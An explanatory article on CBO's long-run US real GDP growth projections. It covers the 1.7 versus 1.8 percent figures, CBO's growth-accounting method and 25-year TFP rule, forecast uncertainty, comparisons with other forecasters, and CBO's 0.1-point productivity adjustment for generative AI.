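# Forecasting US real GDP growth: the Congressional Budget Office's baseline and AI-era projections

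## What a long-run growth forecast says, and where the 1.7 percent figure comes from

A long-run growth forecast is an estimate of how fast an economy's inflation-adjusted output will rise over a decade or more. In the United States, the most influential forecast in practice comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress. In February 2026, CBO projected growth of 2.2 percent for that year and an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. In *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), the Trump White House expects 3.0 percent a year over eleven years. Some economists and AI researchers expect even faster growth if AI raises productivity quickly.

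People also quote CBO's forecast as 1.7 percent. That figure is a thirty-year average, so comparing it with a ten-year forecast makes the gap between the two look wider than it is.

Most long-run forecasts are close to CBO's. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)*, from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects the same 1.8 percent for 2027 to 2036 as CBO. The American Action Forum's 2025 comparison, *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*, shows that the Federal Reserve's long-run projection also matched CBO's. Private forecasters, the OECD and the White House's Office of Management and Budget publish their own forecasts.

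Congress uses the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) growth forecast because much of its budget work requires a growth rate. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, says the forecast is mainly used in the agency's ten-year budget projections and its analyses of proposed laws. Faster growth means more income to tax, so whoever picks the growth rate can considerably change the projected deficit. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage point of annual growth would reduce deficits by about $220 billion over ten years. CBO does not answer to the president, and using one forecast at least lets it score rival tax bills on the same economic assumptions.

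### What the number measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything the economy produces in a period. Real GDP is that value after removing changes in prices. If a country makes the same goods two years in a row but charges 3 percent more for them in the second year, nominal GDP rises 3 percent and real GDP stays the same.

CBO's projection is a baseline, which means it shows the budget and the economy as they would be if current laws generally stayed unchanged. Current law includes changes that Congress has already scheduled. Betz gives the example of the deduction for state and local taxes, which was limited to $40,000 in 2025 and will be limited to $10,000 after 2029. CBO builds the economic effect of that drop into its forecast, even if a future Congress might prevent it. A baseline is therefore a forecast conditional on current law, whereas a president's budget assumes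 that Congress will pass the president's policies.

CBO's February 2026 economic forecast reflects trade policy as of November 20, 2025, and laws and economic developments as of December 3 (CBO 2026, summary). Since then, the Supreme Court has ruled against a large share of the new tariffs, and the war with Iran has raised energy prices. In a September letter reproduced in Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026), CBO projected that inflation in early 2027 would be half a percentage point higher than it had forecast in February.

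CBO also projects potential GDP, its estimate of what the economy can produce with labor and capital employed at their maximum sustainable rates. Actual GDP can exceed potential for a while, when factories run overtime and employers hire almost anyone who applies, and it falls below potential in a recession. Over a decade these swings mostly cancel out, so a long-run forecast is largely a forecast of potential GDP. The two series still differ for years at a time. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), potential GDP grows 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036, while actual GDP growth slows to 1.8 percent as early as 2027.

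### Hours worked and output per hour

One identity organizes nearly every argument about long-run growth. As the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade* puts it, GDP is the number of hours worked multiplied by productivity. For small changes, the growth rates of two things multiplied together roughly add, so:

growth in real GDP ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in output per hour

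Real GDP equals hours worked times output per hour. If hours grow 0.3 percent a year and output per hour grows 1.5 percent, GDP grows about 1.8 percent (1.003 × 1.015 = 1.018045). This identity is true by definition and doesn't explain growth by itself, but a forecaster who uses it has to state where the growth comes from. For example, anyone who expects 3.0 percent GDP growth and 0.3 percent growth in hours must also expect output per hour to rise about 2.7 percent a year.

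Labor productivity is output per hour, and it can rise in two main ways. One is capital deepening, which is growth in the equipment, buildings and software available per hour of work, as when a warehouse buys forklifts for workers who used to push carts. The other is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. A warehouse that lays out its shelves better and ships more with the same staff and forklifts has raised its TFP. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from output growth, and any errors in measuring those contributions affect the result.

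CBO uses a version of the identity with workers in place of hours. It divides potential GDP by the potential labor force and calls the result potential labor force productivity. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) attributed roughly four-fifths of the 1.8 percent annual growth through 2035 to productivity and the rest to a larger labor force, or about 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points.

Labor's contribution to GDP growth will shrink. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that population growth will average 0.3 percent a year over the next decade and 0.1 percent a year after that. Unless immigration picks up or many more people work, a forecast of GDP growth well above 2 percent has to assume strong productivity growth.

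### Tracing the 1.7 percent

In CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), real GDP grows 2.2 percent in 2026, 1.8 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and an average of 1.8 percent a year in both 2029–2030 and 2031–2036. CBO's main table for February 2026 contains no growth rate of 1.7 percent.

The 1.7 percent figure appears in a summary of CBO's data for 2026 to 2056 by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group that campaigns about the national debt, titled *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office's February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026). Projected growth falls from 2.4 percent in 2026 to 1.5 percent at the end of the period and averages 1.7 percent over the thirty years. This average is consistent with CBO's ten-year figures. If growth is 2.4 percent in 2026 and averages 1.8 percent over the next ten years, it has to average about 1.6 percent over the following twenty to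 bring the whole period to 1.7 percent. A decline from 1.8 to 1.5 percent would produce about that average.

CBO projects that real GDP will grow 1.8 percent a year over the coming decade and an average of 1.7 percent a year over three decades, because growth is slower in the later years. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2025) attributes the slowdown to slower growth in the labor force and in its productivity, which slows partly because federal borrowing increases. The Penn Wharton group expects a steeper decline, to 1.1 percent by 2056.

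Other explanations for the 1.7 percent figure are weaker. One is that forecasters measure a year's growth differently. CBO's main table compares the fourth quarter of one year with the fourth quarter of the next, while many other forecasts compare average output across whole years. The choice can matter in a single year, and it probably explains why the Peterson Foundation gives 2.4 percent for 2026 while CBO's table gives 2.2. It hardly matters over a decade of steady growth, because an economy that grows 1.8 percent every year does so on either measure. Potential GDP doesn't explain the figure either, because CBO projects that it will grow at least 1.8 percent a year throughout the decade.

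In its previous ten-year outlook, published in January 2025, CBO projected real GDP growth of 1.9 percent for 2025, 1.8 percent for 2026 and an average of 1.8 percent from then through 2035, so the 1.7 percent figure doesn't come from there either.

The remaining possibility is that the 1.7 percent figure comes from a CBO update in the summer of 2026. A September NJTODAY story, *CBO projects soaring federal deficits and record debt, sounding fiscal alarm* (2026), linked to CBO publication 62704 and reported that CBO had raised its 2026 deficit estimate from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion. Much of the change came from customs revenue, which CBO now expects to fall about $250 billion short of its earlier estimate. The story gives no new growth rate. Later that month, *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections That Will Profoundly Impact* (2026), a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's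 Democrats, still treated the February projections as CBO's most recent baseline. On the same day, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget still gave CBO's growth rate as 1.8 percent.

CBO will probably revise the 1.7 percent figure soon. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reported that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a Minneapolis Fed conference in October that the agency's next forecasts, due early in 2027, will incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth.

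### Ten-year and thirty-year averages

Mixing the two horizons can make the forecast appear to have changed when it hasn't. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Gaudette and Moller (2026) wrote that CBO's 2026 outlook had higher average growth than the previous report, 1.8 percent compared with 1.6 percent, and linked the increase partly to AI. But CBO's previous ten-year outlook also projected 1.8 percent, and the agency described its growth projections after 2026 as generally the same as a year earlier.

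The 1.6 percent most likely comes from the thirty-year projections that CBO published in March 2025. Fidelity's *US Debt To Explode Past World War II Highs* lists that report's rates as 1.6 percent for 2036 to 2045 and 1.4 percent for 2046 to 2055. With CBO's own 1.8 percent for the first decade, the average over the whole period is 1.6 percent. The Fidelity article lists 2 percent for the first decade, which looks like growth in potential GDP and would bring the average nearer to 1.7 percent. Gaudette and Moller seem to have compared a ten-year rate from 2026 with a longer-run rate from 2025.

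Compared over the same periods, CBO's 2025 and 2026 outlooks differ little. The ten-year average growth rate is the same in both, and growth at the end of the thirty-year horizon is 1.4 percent in the 2025 projections and 1.5 percent in the 2026 ones. Gaudette and Moller are right that CBO now expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage point a year to TFP growth over the decade. The ten-year average did not rise because CBO also lowered other parts of its forecast, including the labor supply.

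### What a small gap adds up to

Growth compounds, so each year's increase builds on earlier increases. In the table, each economy starts at 100 and grows at a constant rate.

| Annual growth | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent | 118.4 | 165.8 | 41 |
| 1.8 percent | 119.5 | 170.8 | 39 |
| 3.0 percent | 134.4 | 242.7 | 23 |

After ten years, an economy growing at 3.0 percent a year reaches 134.4 percent of its starting size, and one growing at 1.7 percent reaches 118.4 percent, so the first is about 13.5 percent larger. After thirty years it is about 46 percent larger. At CBO's actual ten-year rate of 1.8 percent, the gap after ten years is 12.4 percent. Using 1.7 percent as the CBO figure in a ten-year comparison with the White House therefore overstates the difference by about one percent of GDP.

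For small gaps between growth rates, the difference in GDP is roughly the gap in percentage points multiplied by the number of years. A gap of 0.1 point comes to about 1 percent of GDP over ten years and about 3 percent over thirty. This estimate is a little low for larger gaps. For growth of 1.7 percent against 3.0 percent over ten years, it gives 13 percent, while the exact difference is 13.5 percent.

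CBO expects federal debt to reach $56.2 trillion in 2036, or 120.2 percent of GDP, which implies an economy of nearly $47 trillion in that year's prices. An extra tenth of a percentage point of growth each year until then would raise 2036 output by about 1 percent, or roughly $470 billion.

Published rates are also rounded. A forecast of 1.74 percent appears as 1.7 and one of 1.76 percent as 1.8, but the resulting economies differ in size by only 0.2 percent after ten years. Even the unrounded differences are small compared with the uncertainty in CBO's own forecasts. CBO estimated a roughly two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent, and the same chance that nominal GDP growth would average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation near 2 percent, real growth of 3.0 percent a year would put nominal growth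 close to the top of that range.

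## How CBO builds its growth forecast

CBO projects growth with two models. A growth model estimates potential GDP from the number of workers, the amount of capital and how efficiently businesses use both. A macroeconometric model is a large system of equations estimated from past data on spending, prices, employment and interest rates. CBO uses it to project how far actual GDP will stray from potential over the next few years and how quickly it will come back.

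Two working papers by CBO staff document the procedure. Shackleton's *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO's Forecasting Growth Model* (2018) covers the growth model, and Arnold's *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast* (2018) covers the forecast as a whole. CBO relies on its short-run model for the first five years and on estimates of economic capacity for the last five, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026). CBO's growth forecast for the early 2030s is therefore almost entirely an estimate of potential GDP growth.

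### Workers and hours

CBO first projects the number of people at each age from births, deaths and net immigration. The February 2026 forecast uses population projections that reflect laws and policies in place on September 30, 2025. Births over the next decade hardly affect the size of the workforce, since a child born in 2027 will be nine in 2036, and deaths change slowly. Most of the uncertainty about the number of workers therefore comes from immigration and the share of adults who choose to work.

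CBO next estimates the potential labor force, the number of people aged 16 or older who would be working or looking for work if the economy were running at its maximum sustainable rate. To do this, it multiplies the adult population by a potential participation rate. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* page lists a separate method paper on recent participation trends and whether they persist over ten years. In the February 2026 forecast, CBO projects that participation will fall from 62.5 percent of adults in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 because the makeup of the population is changing, mostly through aging. That would leave about 1 percent fewer workers in 2036 than the 2025 rate would, which takes a little under 0.1 percentage point a year off labor force growth.

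CBO then converts the number of workers into hours of work. It subtracts the unemployment that exists even in a healthy economy, which it expects to be 4.2 percent in the 2030s, and excludes people who work for governments, farms, households and nonprofit institutions. It multiplies the remaining number by average hours to get potential hours in the nonfarm business sector, which produces roughly three-quarters of GDP.

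### Capital services

Workers produce more when they have more equipment, buildings and software, so CBO also projects capital. Its growth model uses the services that capital provides each year, which can grow at a different rate from the value of the capital stock. A business that spends $1,000 on a laptop that lasts four years needs at least $250 of use from it each year to recover the cost, while $1,000 spent on a building that lasts forty years needs to return only $25 a year plus interest. When companies shift their spending from buildings to computers and software, capital services grow faster than the stock.

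Future capital services depend on investment, which depends partly on the federal budget. When the Treasury borrows more, some of the saving that would have paid for factories and software goes into government bonds instead, which economists call crowding out. CBO's growth forecast therefore depends on its deficit forecast, which in turn depends on growth. Shackleton notes that the growth model helps CBO keep its projections of labor and capital consistent with its projections of taxes on the income from each.

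### The production function

CBO combines these inputs in what Betz calls a Solow-type model, after the economist Robert Solow, who in the 1950s split growth into contributions from labor, capital and technical progress. Mason, in *CBO Forecasts*, writes out the equation for the nonfarm business sector:

Y = A × L^(1−a) × K^a

- Y is potential output in the nonfarm business sector.
- L is labor, in potential hours.
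- K is capital services.
- A is potential TFP, the efficiency with which businesses use labor and capital.
- a is the weight on capital, and 1−a is the weight on labor.

The two weights add up to one, so doubling both labor and capital doubles output. Economists usually set each weight to the share of business income that goes to workers or to the owners of capital. CBO works with an approximation for growth rates:

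growth in Y ≈ growth in A + (1−a) × growth in L + a × growth in K

For example, if capital has a weight of 0.3, a common textbook value, and hours grow 0.4 percent a year, capital services 2.4 percent and TFP 1.0 percent, then output grows about 1.0 + (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 2.4) = 2.0 percent. Output per hour grows 1.6 percent. TFP accounts for 1.0 point of that, and capital deepening accounts for the other 0.6 (the capital weight times the 2.0-point gap between growth in capital and growth in hours).

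The equation also gives the long-run effect of a change in TFP, which is larger than the change itself. Faster TFP growth raises income, some of that income pays for investment, and the extra capital raises output again. Capital eventually grows at the same rate as output. Putting the same growth rate g on both sides of the equation and solving for it gives:

g = (growth in A) ÷ (1−a) + growth in L

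With a labor weight of 0.7, an extra 0.1 point of TFP growth eventually adds about 0.14 point to growth in the nonfarm business sector, or about 0.1 point to GDP growth. An extra 0.1 point of growth in hours adds only 0.07 point to the sector's growth at first, because the existing equipment is spread over more hours of work. It adds the full 0.1 point after investment catches up.

### The other sectors and the total

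For the rest of the economy, which consists of farms, governments, households and nonprofit institutions, and housing, CBO mostly extrapolates the trend in labor productivity, Mason explains, rather than using a production function. One reason is that official statistics don't measure these sectors' output independently. Government services have no market price, so statisticians value them largely by what they cost, and a production function would partly be using costs to explain costs. Betz gives the example of public highways. They earn almost no return in the national accounts because hardly anyone pays to use them, but they make private trucking firms more productive, and CBO records that benefit as higher TFP in private business.

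CBO adds up the sectors to get potential GDP. FRED's *Real Potential Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a data series at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists the results by quarter. CBO projects that potential GDP will rise from $28.93 trillion in the last quarter of 2035 to $29.44 trillion a year later, in 2017 dollars. This is an increase of 1.76 percent, which CBO's tables round to 1.8.

CBO has used this outline for decades. An early memorandum by Arnold and the method paper CBO (2001) both treat the nonfarm business sector separately from the other sectors.

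### The 25-year rule for TFP

Total factor productivity (TFP) has the most influence on the ten-year forecast and the least evidence behind it. Betz, of CBO's Macroeconomic Analysis Division, explained in July 2025 that the agency projects TFP's long-run growth rate as a weighted average of its growth over 25 years. CBO then makes separate adjustments for new policies and economic shifts that differ sharply from those in that period.

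A 25-year average responds slowly when the trend changes. Suppose TFP had grown 1.0 percent a year for decades and then moved permanently to 2.0 percent. With equal weights, each new year at the higher rate replaces one at the lower rate, so the estimate rises by 0.04 point a year. An average that gives more weight to recent years catches up sooner. The table compares equal weights with weights that fall steadily from the newest year to the oldest.

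| Years after the change | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate with weights favoring recent years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 percent | 1.08 percent |
| 5 | 1.20 percent | 1.35 percent |
| 10 | 1.40 percent | 1.63 percent |
| 15 | 1.60 percent | 1.83 percent |
| 25 | 2.00 percent | 2.00 percent |

If TFP growth doubled, the equal-weight estimate would still be 0.8 percentage points too low five years later. Under the long-run formula, that would make estimated growth in the nonfarm business sector more than one percentage point too low. Even the faster-adjusting average would have closed only about a third of the gap by then.

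A long average can also change just because old years drop out of it. A 25-year window that ends in 2025 begins in 2001, and TFP grew so fast between 2001 and 2003 that CBO made a separate adjustment for those years in its 2009 projections. A window that ends in 2028 will exclude all three years. If growth in each of them was 1 point above the average, and growth in the years that replace them is average, an equal-weight estimate would fall by 0.12 point. Unless TFP grows faster than its long-run average for the next few years, the rule will probably lower CBO's estimate.

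The case for a long average is that TFP growth is erratic. If growth in a single year typically differs from its trend by 1 percentage point, a five-year average will typically be off by about 0.45 point and a 25-year average by 0.2. A forecaster who used five years of data would notice a half-point acceleration in the trend much sooner, but would also mistake temporary swings for accelerations several times. The choice depends on how often the trend changes, and economists have only a few past changes to learn from.

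Critics find the rule too passive. The Cato Institute quotes Arnold's admission that TFP is hard to project because it is "by definition, a measure of unexplained growth in output," and replies that extrapolating past trends is lazy. Its main complaint is that CBO underestimated growth in the 1980s and late 1990s. After the 2008 financial crisis, growth fell short of CBO's forecasts. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate point out that in 2007 CBO projected an economy for 2017 about 13 percent larger than the actual one, and that it cut its estimates of potential GDP step by step over the following years. An average that adjusts slowly would produce errors in both directions, although CBO revised more than TFP. Cato's remedy is less clear, since any other way of projecting TFP also has to start from past data.

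CBO makes adjustments to compensate for its slow-moving average, and Betz gives several examples. CBO estimates that an extra dollar of infrastructure raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents, so it raises its TFP projection when Congress spends more on roads. A $500 billion increase in infrastructure spending would raise real GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if Congress cut other spending to fund it, and by 0.05 percent if the Treasury borrowed the money, because borrowing crowds out private investment. CBO makes a similar adjustment for AI of about 0.1 percentage point a year.

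These adjustments let CBO respond to a change before it shows up in the average, but someone has to estimate the size of each one. If AI raised TFP growth by a full percentage point and CBO had allowed for only a tenth of a point, the rest would enter the forecast through the average, at the speed shown in the table. CBO also risks counting an effect twice, because a policy that began ten years ago has already affected ten of the years in the average. Betz said CBO was working on ways to better align the effects of recent policies with its TFP baseline. In its April 2026 transparency report, CBO promised a paper this year on how it assesses the effects of research and development, one of the main things it adjusts for.

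### From potential to actual GDP

Actual GDP can differ from potential GDP for several years. A tax cut or a government shutdown can change how much people buy long before it changes how much the economy can produce, and CBO uses its macroeconometric model to estimate those effects. In the last years of the projection, CBO returns output and unemployment to their sustainable levels. Its February forecast shows unemployment rising to 4.6 percent in 2026 and returning to 4.2 percent in 2032.

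CBO projects that from 2026 to 2030 actual GDP will grow an average of 1.9 percent a year and potential GDP 2.1 percent. Over five years, that difference adds up to about 1 percent of GDP. In this forecast, some of the capacity the economy gains by 2030 therefore either goes unused or only replaces output that the economy was already producing above its sustainable level. After 2030, actual and potential GDP both grow at a rounded rate of 1.8 percent a year.

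The clearest account of how a law enters the forecast is a February working paper (CBO 2026) on the 2025 reconciliation act, the large tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025. CBO first estimates how much of the money people will spend. It assumes that households that can't borrow and save freely spend every extra dollar of income in the year they receive it. Other households spend about 2 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income, because they spread the gain over many years. Tax cuts for lower-income households therefore raise demand more per dollar, since fewer of those households can borrow and save freely.

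CBO then multiplies the initial spending by a factor that accounts for later effects, including the Federal Reserve's tendency to keep interest rates higher when demand is strong. In CBO's central estimate, an extra dollar of demand adds 97 cents to output in the first quarter, 23 cents in the second and 3 cents in the third. The effect is negative from the fourth quarter on. The cumulative effect is $1.15 after one year and 50 cents after two, with a plausible range of 17 to 83 cents for the two-year total. A tax cut of this kind therefore adds to growth in its first year and subtracts from it in the second.

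For 2025 and 2026, CBO estimated the law's effect on GDP entirely with this short-term model. For 2027, 2028 and 2029, it gave the short-term model weights of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 and the rest to its policy growth model, a simplified version of the growth model that treats the whole economy as one sector. From 2030 on, it used only the policy growth model. In that model, extra spending has no lasting effect, and the law can raise GDP only by changing how much people work, how much businesses invest or how productive they are.

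### What makes up the February 2026 forecast

CBO attributes the slowdown in potential GDP growth, from 2.1 percent a year through 2030 to 1.8 percent afterward, to potential labor force productivity.

CBO's employment projections can be used to roughly divide its forecast of GDP growth between workers and productivity. CBO expects payrolls to grow by an average of 105,000 jobs a month in 2026, 31,000 in 2027 and 42,000 to 45,000 from 2028 on. With about 159 million jobs today, that is growth of about 0.4 percent a year to 2030 and a little over 0.3 percent afterward. If the potential labor force grows at about the same rate as jobs, productivity accounts for the rest of GDP growth.

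| Period | Potential GDP growth | Labor force (rough estimate) | Productivity per worker (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 2.1 percent | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 2031–2036 | 1.8 percent | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |

These estimates could be off by a tenth of a percentage point or so, partly because payroll growth in 2026 includes a rebound from a weak 2025. They are consistent with CBO's explanation, since productivity accounts for most of the decline. The timing of investment probably contributes too. CBO projects that growth in business investment will slow through 2029 before picking up again, which would leave workers in the early 2030s with less new equipment than they would otherwise have had. Investment still grows faster than potential GDP throughout the decade, so capital per worker keeps rising.

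CBO has lowered its labor force projection more than any other part of its growth forecast since the previous outlook. Its overall growth forecast is about the same as a year ago, but it now relies more on productivity and less on the labor force. Fortune (2026) reported that CBO expects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it did in 2025. If about four in five of them would have worked, that is roughly 1 percent of the labor force, or 0.1 percentage point of growth a year. CBO adds about the same amount for AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the same comparison, noting that CBO still arrives at 1.8 percent growth after adding 0.1 point for AI because it expects less immigration.

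Immigration can change labor force growth quickly. Federal Reserve staff (2026) estimate potential labor force growth at 1.13 percent in 2024, 0.75 percent in 2025 and 0.04 percent in 2026. Slower population growth explains about 1.0 point of that 1.1-point drop, and falling participation explains the other 0.1. With a labor weight of 0.7, this drop would lower potential GDP growth by about three-quarters of a point before businesses adjusted their investment. CBO seems more optimistic about 2026 than the Fed's staff. It projects payroll growth of 105,000 a month with unemployment almost unchanged, which is hardly possible unless the labor force grows too.

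Lower immigration and aging both shrink the workforce, but immigration also affects productivity. According to Betz, the surge in immigration in the early 2020s affected TFP in two ways. The new arrivals were younger and had less education than the average American, so more of them worked in low-productivity jobs, which lowered TFP for about five years. The surge also increased the number of scientists and engineers, which raises innovation and TFP slowly over a decade. Lower immigration should reverse both effects, raising average productivity a little at first because fewer people take low-paid jobs, and reducing innovation later. The early gain in productivity doesn't make up for the lost workers, so GDP is smaller, although GDP per person may change very little.

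### The tax law and the tariffs

In its January 2026 update, CBO (2026) attributes the faster growth of 2026 mainly to the reconciliation act. The end of the 43-day government shutdown also helps. In October 2025, CBO estimated that the shutdown would reduce annualized growth in the fourth quarter by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on its length, and that the economy would recover all but $7 billion to $14 billion of the lost output. This rebound is why CBO projects that growth will jump from 1.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Much of that increase is delayed spending, so it is weak evidence about the trend.

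The act's boost to demand fades in 2027 and 2028. By then, CBO expects the act's incentives to work and invest to support growth. The American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* cites the new exemptions for tips and overtime pay, which let people keep more of what they earn for an extra hour. CBO also expects the act to raise interest rates through 2034, first because the Federal Reserve responds to stronger demand and later because federal debt is larger. Higher rates discourage some of the investment that the tax breaks encourage. Lawder and Cowan, reporting on the February outlook, wrote that larger deficits and reduced immigration weaken the act's boost to growth.

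The effects on TFP also go both ways. In the version the House passed in May 2025, the provisions that Betz says raise TFP include tax breaks for research, more oil and gas leasing, and auctions of radio spectrum, which improve wireless service. Stricter immigration rules lower TFP because they reduce the number of scientists and engineers, and changes to student aid lower it because fewer people finish a degree.

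CBO expects tariffs to slow trade and growth through 2026 by making imported parts and goods more expensive. In its forecast, tariffs also keep inflation above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target until 2030, which limits how far the Fed can cut interest rates. But tariff revenue reduces federal borrowing, which leaves more money for private investment. CBO finished its trade assumptions in November 2025, before the Supreme Court ruled against many of the tariffs, so they are probably the most outdated part of the forecast. Without those tariffs, prices would rise more slowly, but deficits would be larger.

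### How uncertain CBO says it is

CBO aims to put its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. It estimates a two-thirds chance that real GDP growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. If its errors follow a normal distribution, that range implies about a one in ten chance that the economy shrinks over the year and about a one in three chance that it grows more than 3 percent, so a single year of 3 percent growth would be weak evidence against a long-run forecast of 1.8 percent. CBO also estimates a two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 will be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent, and the same chance that inflation will be between 1.7 and 3.7 percent.

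For the longer run, CBO publishes a range for growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation. It estimates a two-thirds chance that growth will average between 3.7 and 6.0 percent over the two years from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. The equivalent range for the twelve years from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036 is 2.7 to 5.1 percent. Both ranges extend about 1.2 points either side of the middle.

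It is surprising that the range doesn't narrow, because good and bad years should offset each other over a decade. The year 2025 was nearly over when CBO made the forecast, so almost all of the uncertainty in the two-year average comes from 2026. If errors in later years were equally large and unrelated to each other, the range for the whole period would be only about 0.6 point on either side. CBO's range is twice as wide, which suggests that its errors persist from year to year. A forecaster who has the trend in productivity or inflation wrong will miss in the same direction every year, and a 25-year average makes such a mistake slow to correct.

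### How CBO compares with other forecasters

CBO compares its projections with three others. Blue Chip Economic Indicators is a monthly publication that collects more than 40 private forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The Federal Reserve publishes the median projection of the officials who set interest rates. The White House (2026) printed year-by-year figures from the fall of 2025 for CBO, Blue Chip and the Federal Reserve in the economic assumptions for its 2027 budget. The American Action Forum gives the Fed's December 2025 update.

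| Forecast of real GDP growth | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2031–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Blue Chip, October 2025 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Federal Reserve, September 2025 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Federal Reserve, December 2025 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | not given |

The White House table also gives CBO's single-year growth rate for 2035 as 1.7 percent, from the January 2025 outlook. That outlook's average for the decade was still 1.8 percent.

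The American Action Forum called CBO's view more pessimistic than the others, but it is only slightly so. From 2027 on, CBO's growth forecast is 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points below Blue Chip's and at most 0.2 points below the Federal Reserve's. The unemployment forecasts differ more, with the Fed expecting 4.2 percent in 2027 and CBO 4.5 percent. CBO has to assume that Congress won't change current law, while private forecasters can assume that it will. The White House notes that nobody knows how much of the administration's agenda the Blue Chip panel and Fed officials have included in their forecasts.

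The forecasters are also not very independent. They all work from the same official data, and CBO publishes its estimates of potential GDP, so a private economist can start from them. Their agreement is better evidence that CBO uses ordinary methods than that 1.8 percent is correct. Forecasters revise their near-term forecasts quickly. Fed officials raised their forecast for 2026 from 1.8 to 2.3 percent between September and December 2025. That change was larger than any gap between CBO and the others from 2027 on.

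## How CBO accounts for AI

CBO's February 2026 forecast is the first to explicitly account for AI. The agency assumes that generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, will raise growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.1 percentage point a year over the coming decade. That would make the economy about 1 percent larger in 2036 than it would be without the technology. Fourteen months earlier, CBO had published a report on AI without estimating its contribution to growth.

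### From a qualitative report to a number

CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, published in December 2024, describes how AI could affect growth, employment, wages and the federal budget. The House Budget Committee, which held a roundtable on AI in 2024, commissioned the report. CBO was uncertain about the size, timing and even the direction of AI's effect on the budget.

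The House Budget Committee (2024) called the analysis "top-line" and "qualitative" and published excerpts. In them, CBO wrote that AI could transform society as the steam engine and electrification did. It also noted that generative AI can complement low-skilled workers within an occupation, whereas earlier forms of AI had raised the wages of some skilled workers. In CBO's budget examples, AI might help the Internal Revenue Service collect more tax through better audits and reduce Medicare's losses to fraud, but it might also improve government services so much that agencies would spend more on them.

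In July 2025, Betz explained CBO's TFP adjustments to a seminar of business economists, using examples from infrastructure, immigration and the House tax bill but none from AI. On October 31, Betz and a colleague, Molly Shatto, presented on forecasting TFP to CBO's Panel of Economic Advisers, and Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London responded, according to the agenda published by CBO (2025). The agency finalized its forecast on December 3. Its January 2026 update listed generative AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028 but did not estimate the size of its effect. The full outlook, published in February, included an estimate.

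### What the 0.1 point covers

The estimate appears on page 38 of the outlook. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that it applies to TFP in the nonfarm business sector. That sector produces about three-quarters of GDP, so an extra 0.1 point of TFP growth there directly adds only about 0.075 point to GDP growth, or roughly 0.8 percent of GDP by 2036. The rest of the 1 percent increase comes from the extra investment that follows.

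Dynan and colleagues use CBO's scenario analysis to estimate that 0.5 point of extra TFP growth would make GDP about 5 percent higher after ten years. That is five times the 1 percent that CBO attributes to AI, in proportion to the larger increase in TFP growth.

CBO's estimate of AI's effect on growth includes the spread of AI applications that were already in production when CBO made the forecast, better organization of work around them, and the related investment. For example, it covers the gains when a customer service department learns to handle twice as many calls with a chatbot. It excludes any tool that no company sold in 2025, even one that turns out to be very useful in 2031.

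The 0.1 point also excludes gains at governments and nonprofit institutions, including many hospitals and universities, because they are outside the nonfarm business sector. It would therefore not include the better tax audits and fraud detection described in the 2024 report, although these might matter a good deal to the budget.

CBO's labor market projections also show no sign of lasting job losses from AI. By contrast, in the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, AI raises the unemployment rate by 2 percentage points and lowers the labor force participation rate by 4.

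CBO has also not published an estimate of AI's effect after the first decade, which matters for the projected thirty-year average growth rate of 1.7 percent. If the boost ended in 2036, GDP would stay about 1 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and annual growth would fall back by 0.1 percentage points. If the boost continued at the same pace, GDP would be about 3 percent larger after thirty years. The boost could plausibly end if the gains come mainly from adopting existing tools, since a company that reorganizes its call center around a chatbot gets that gain only once.

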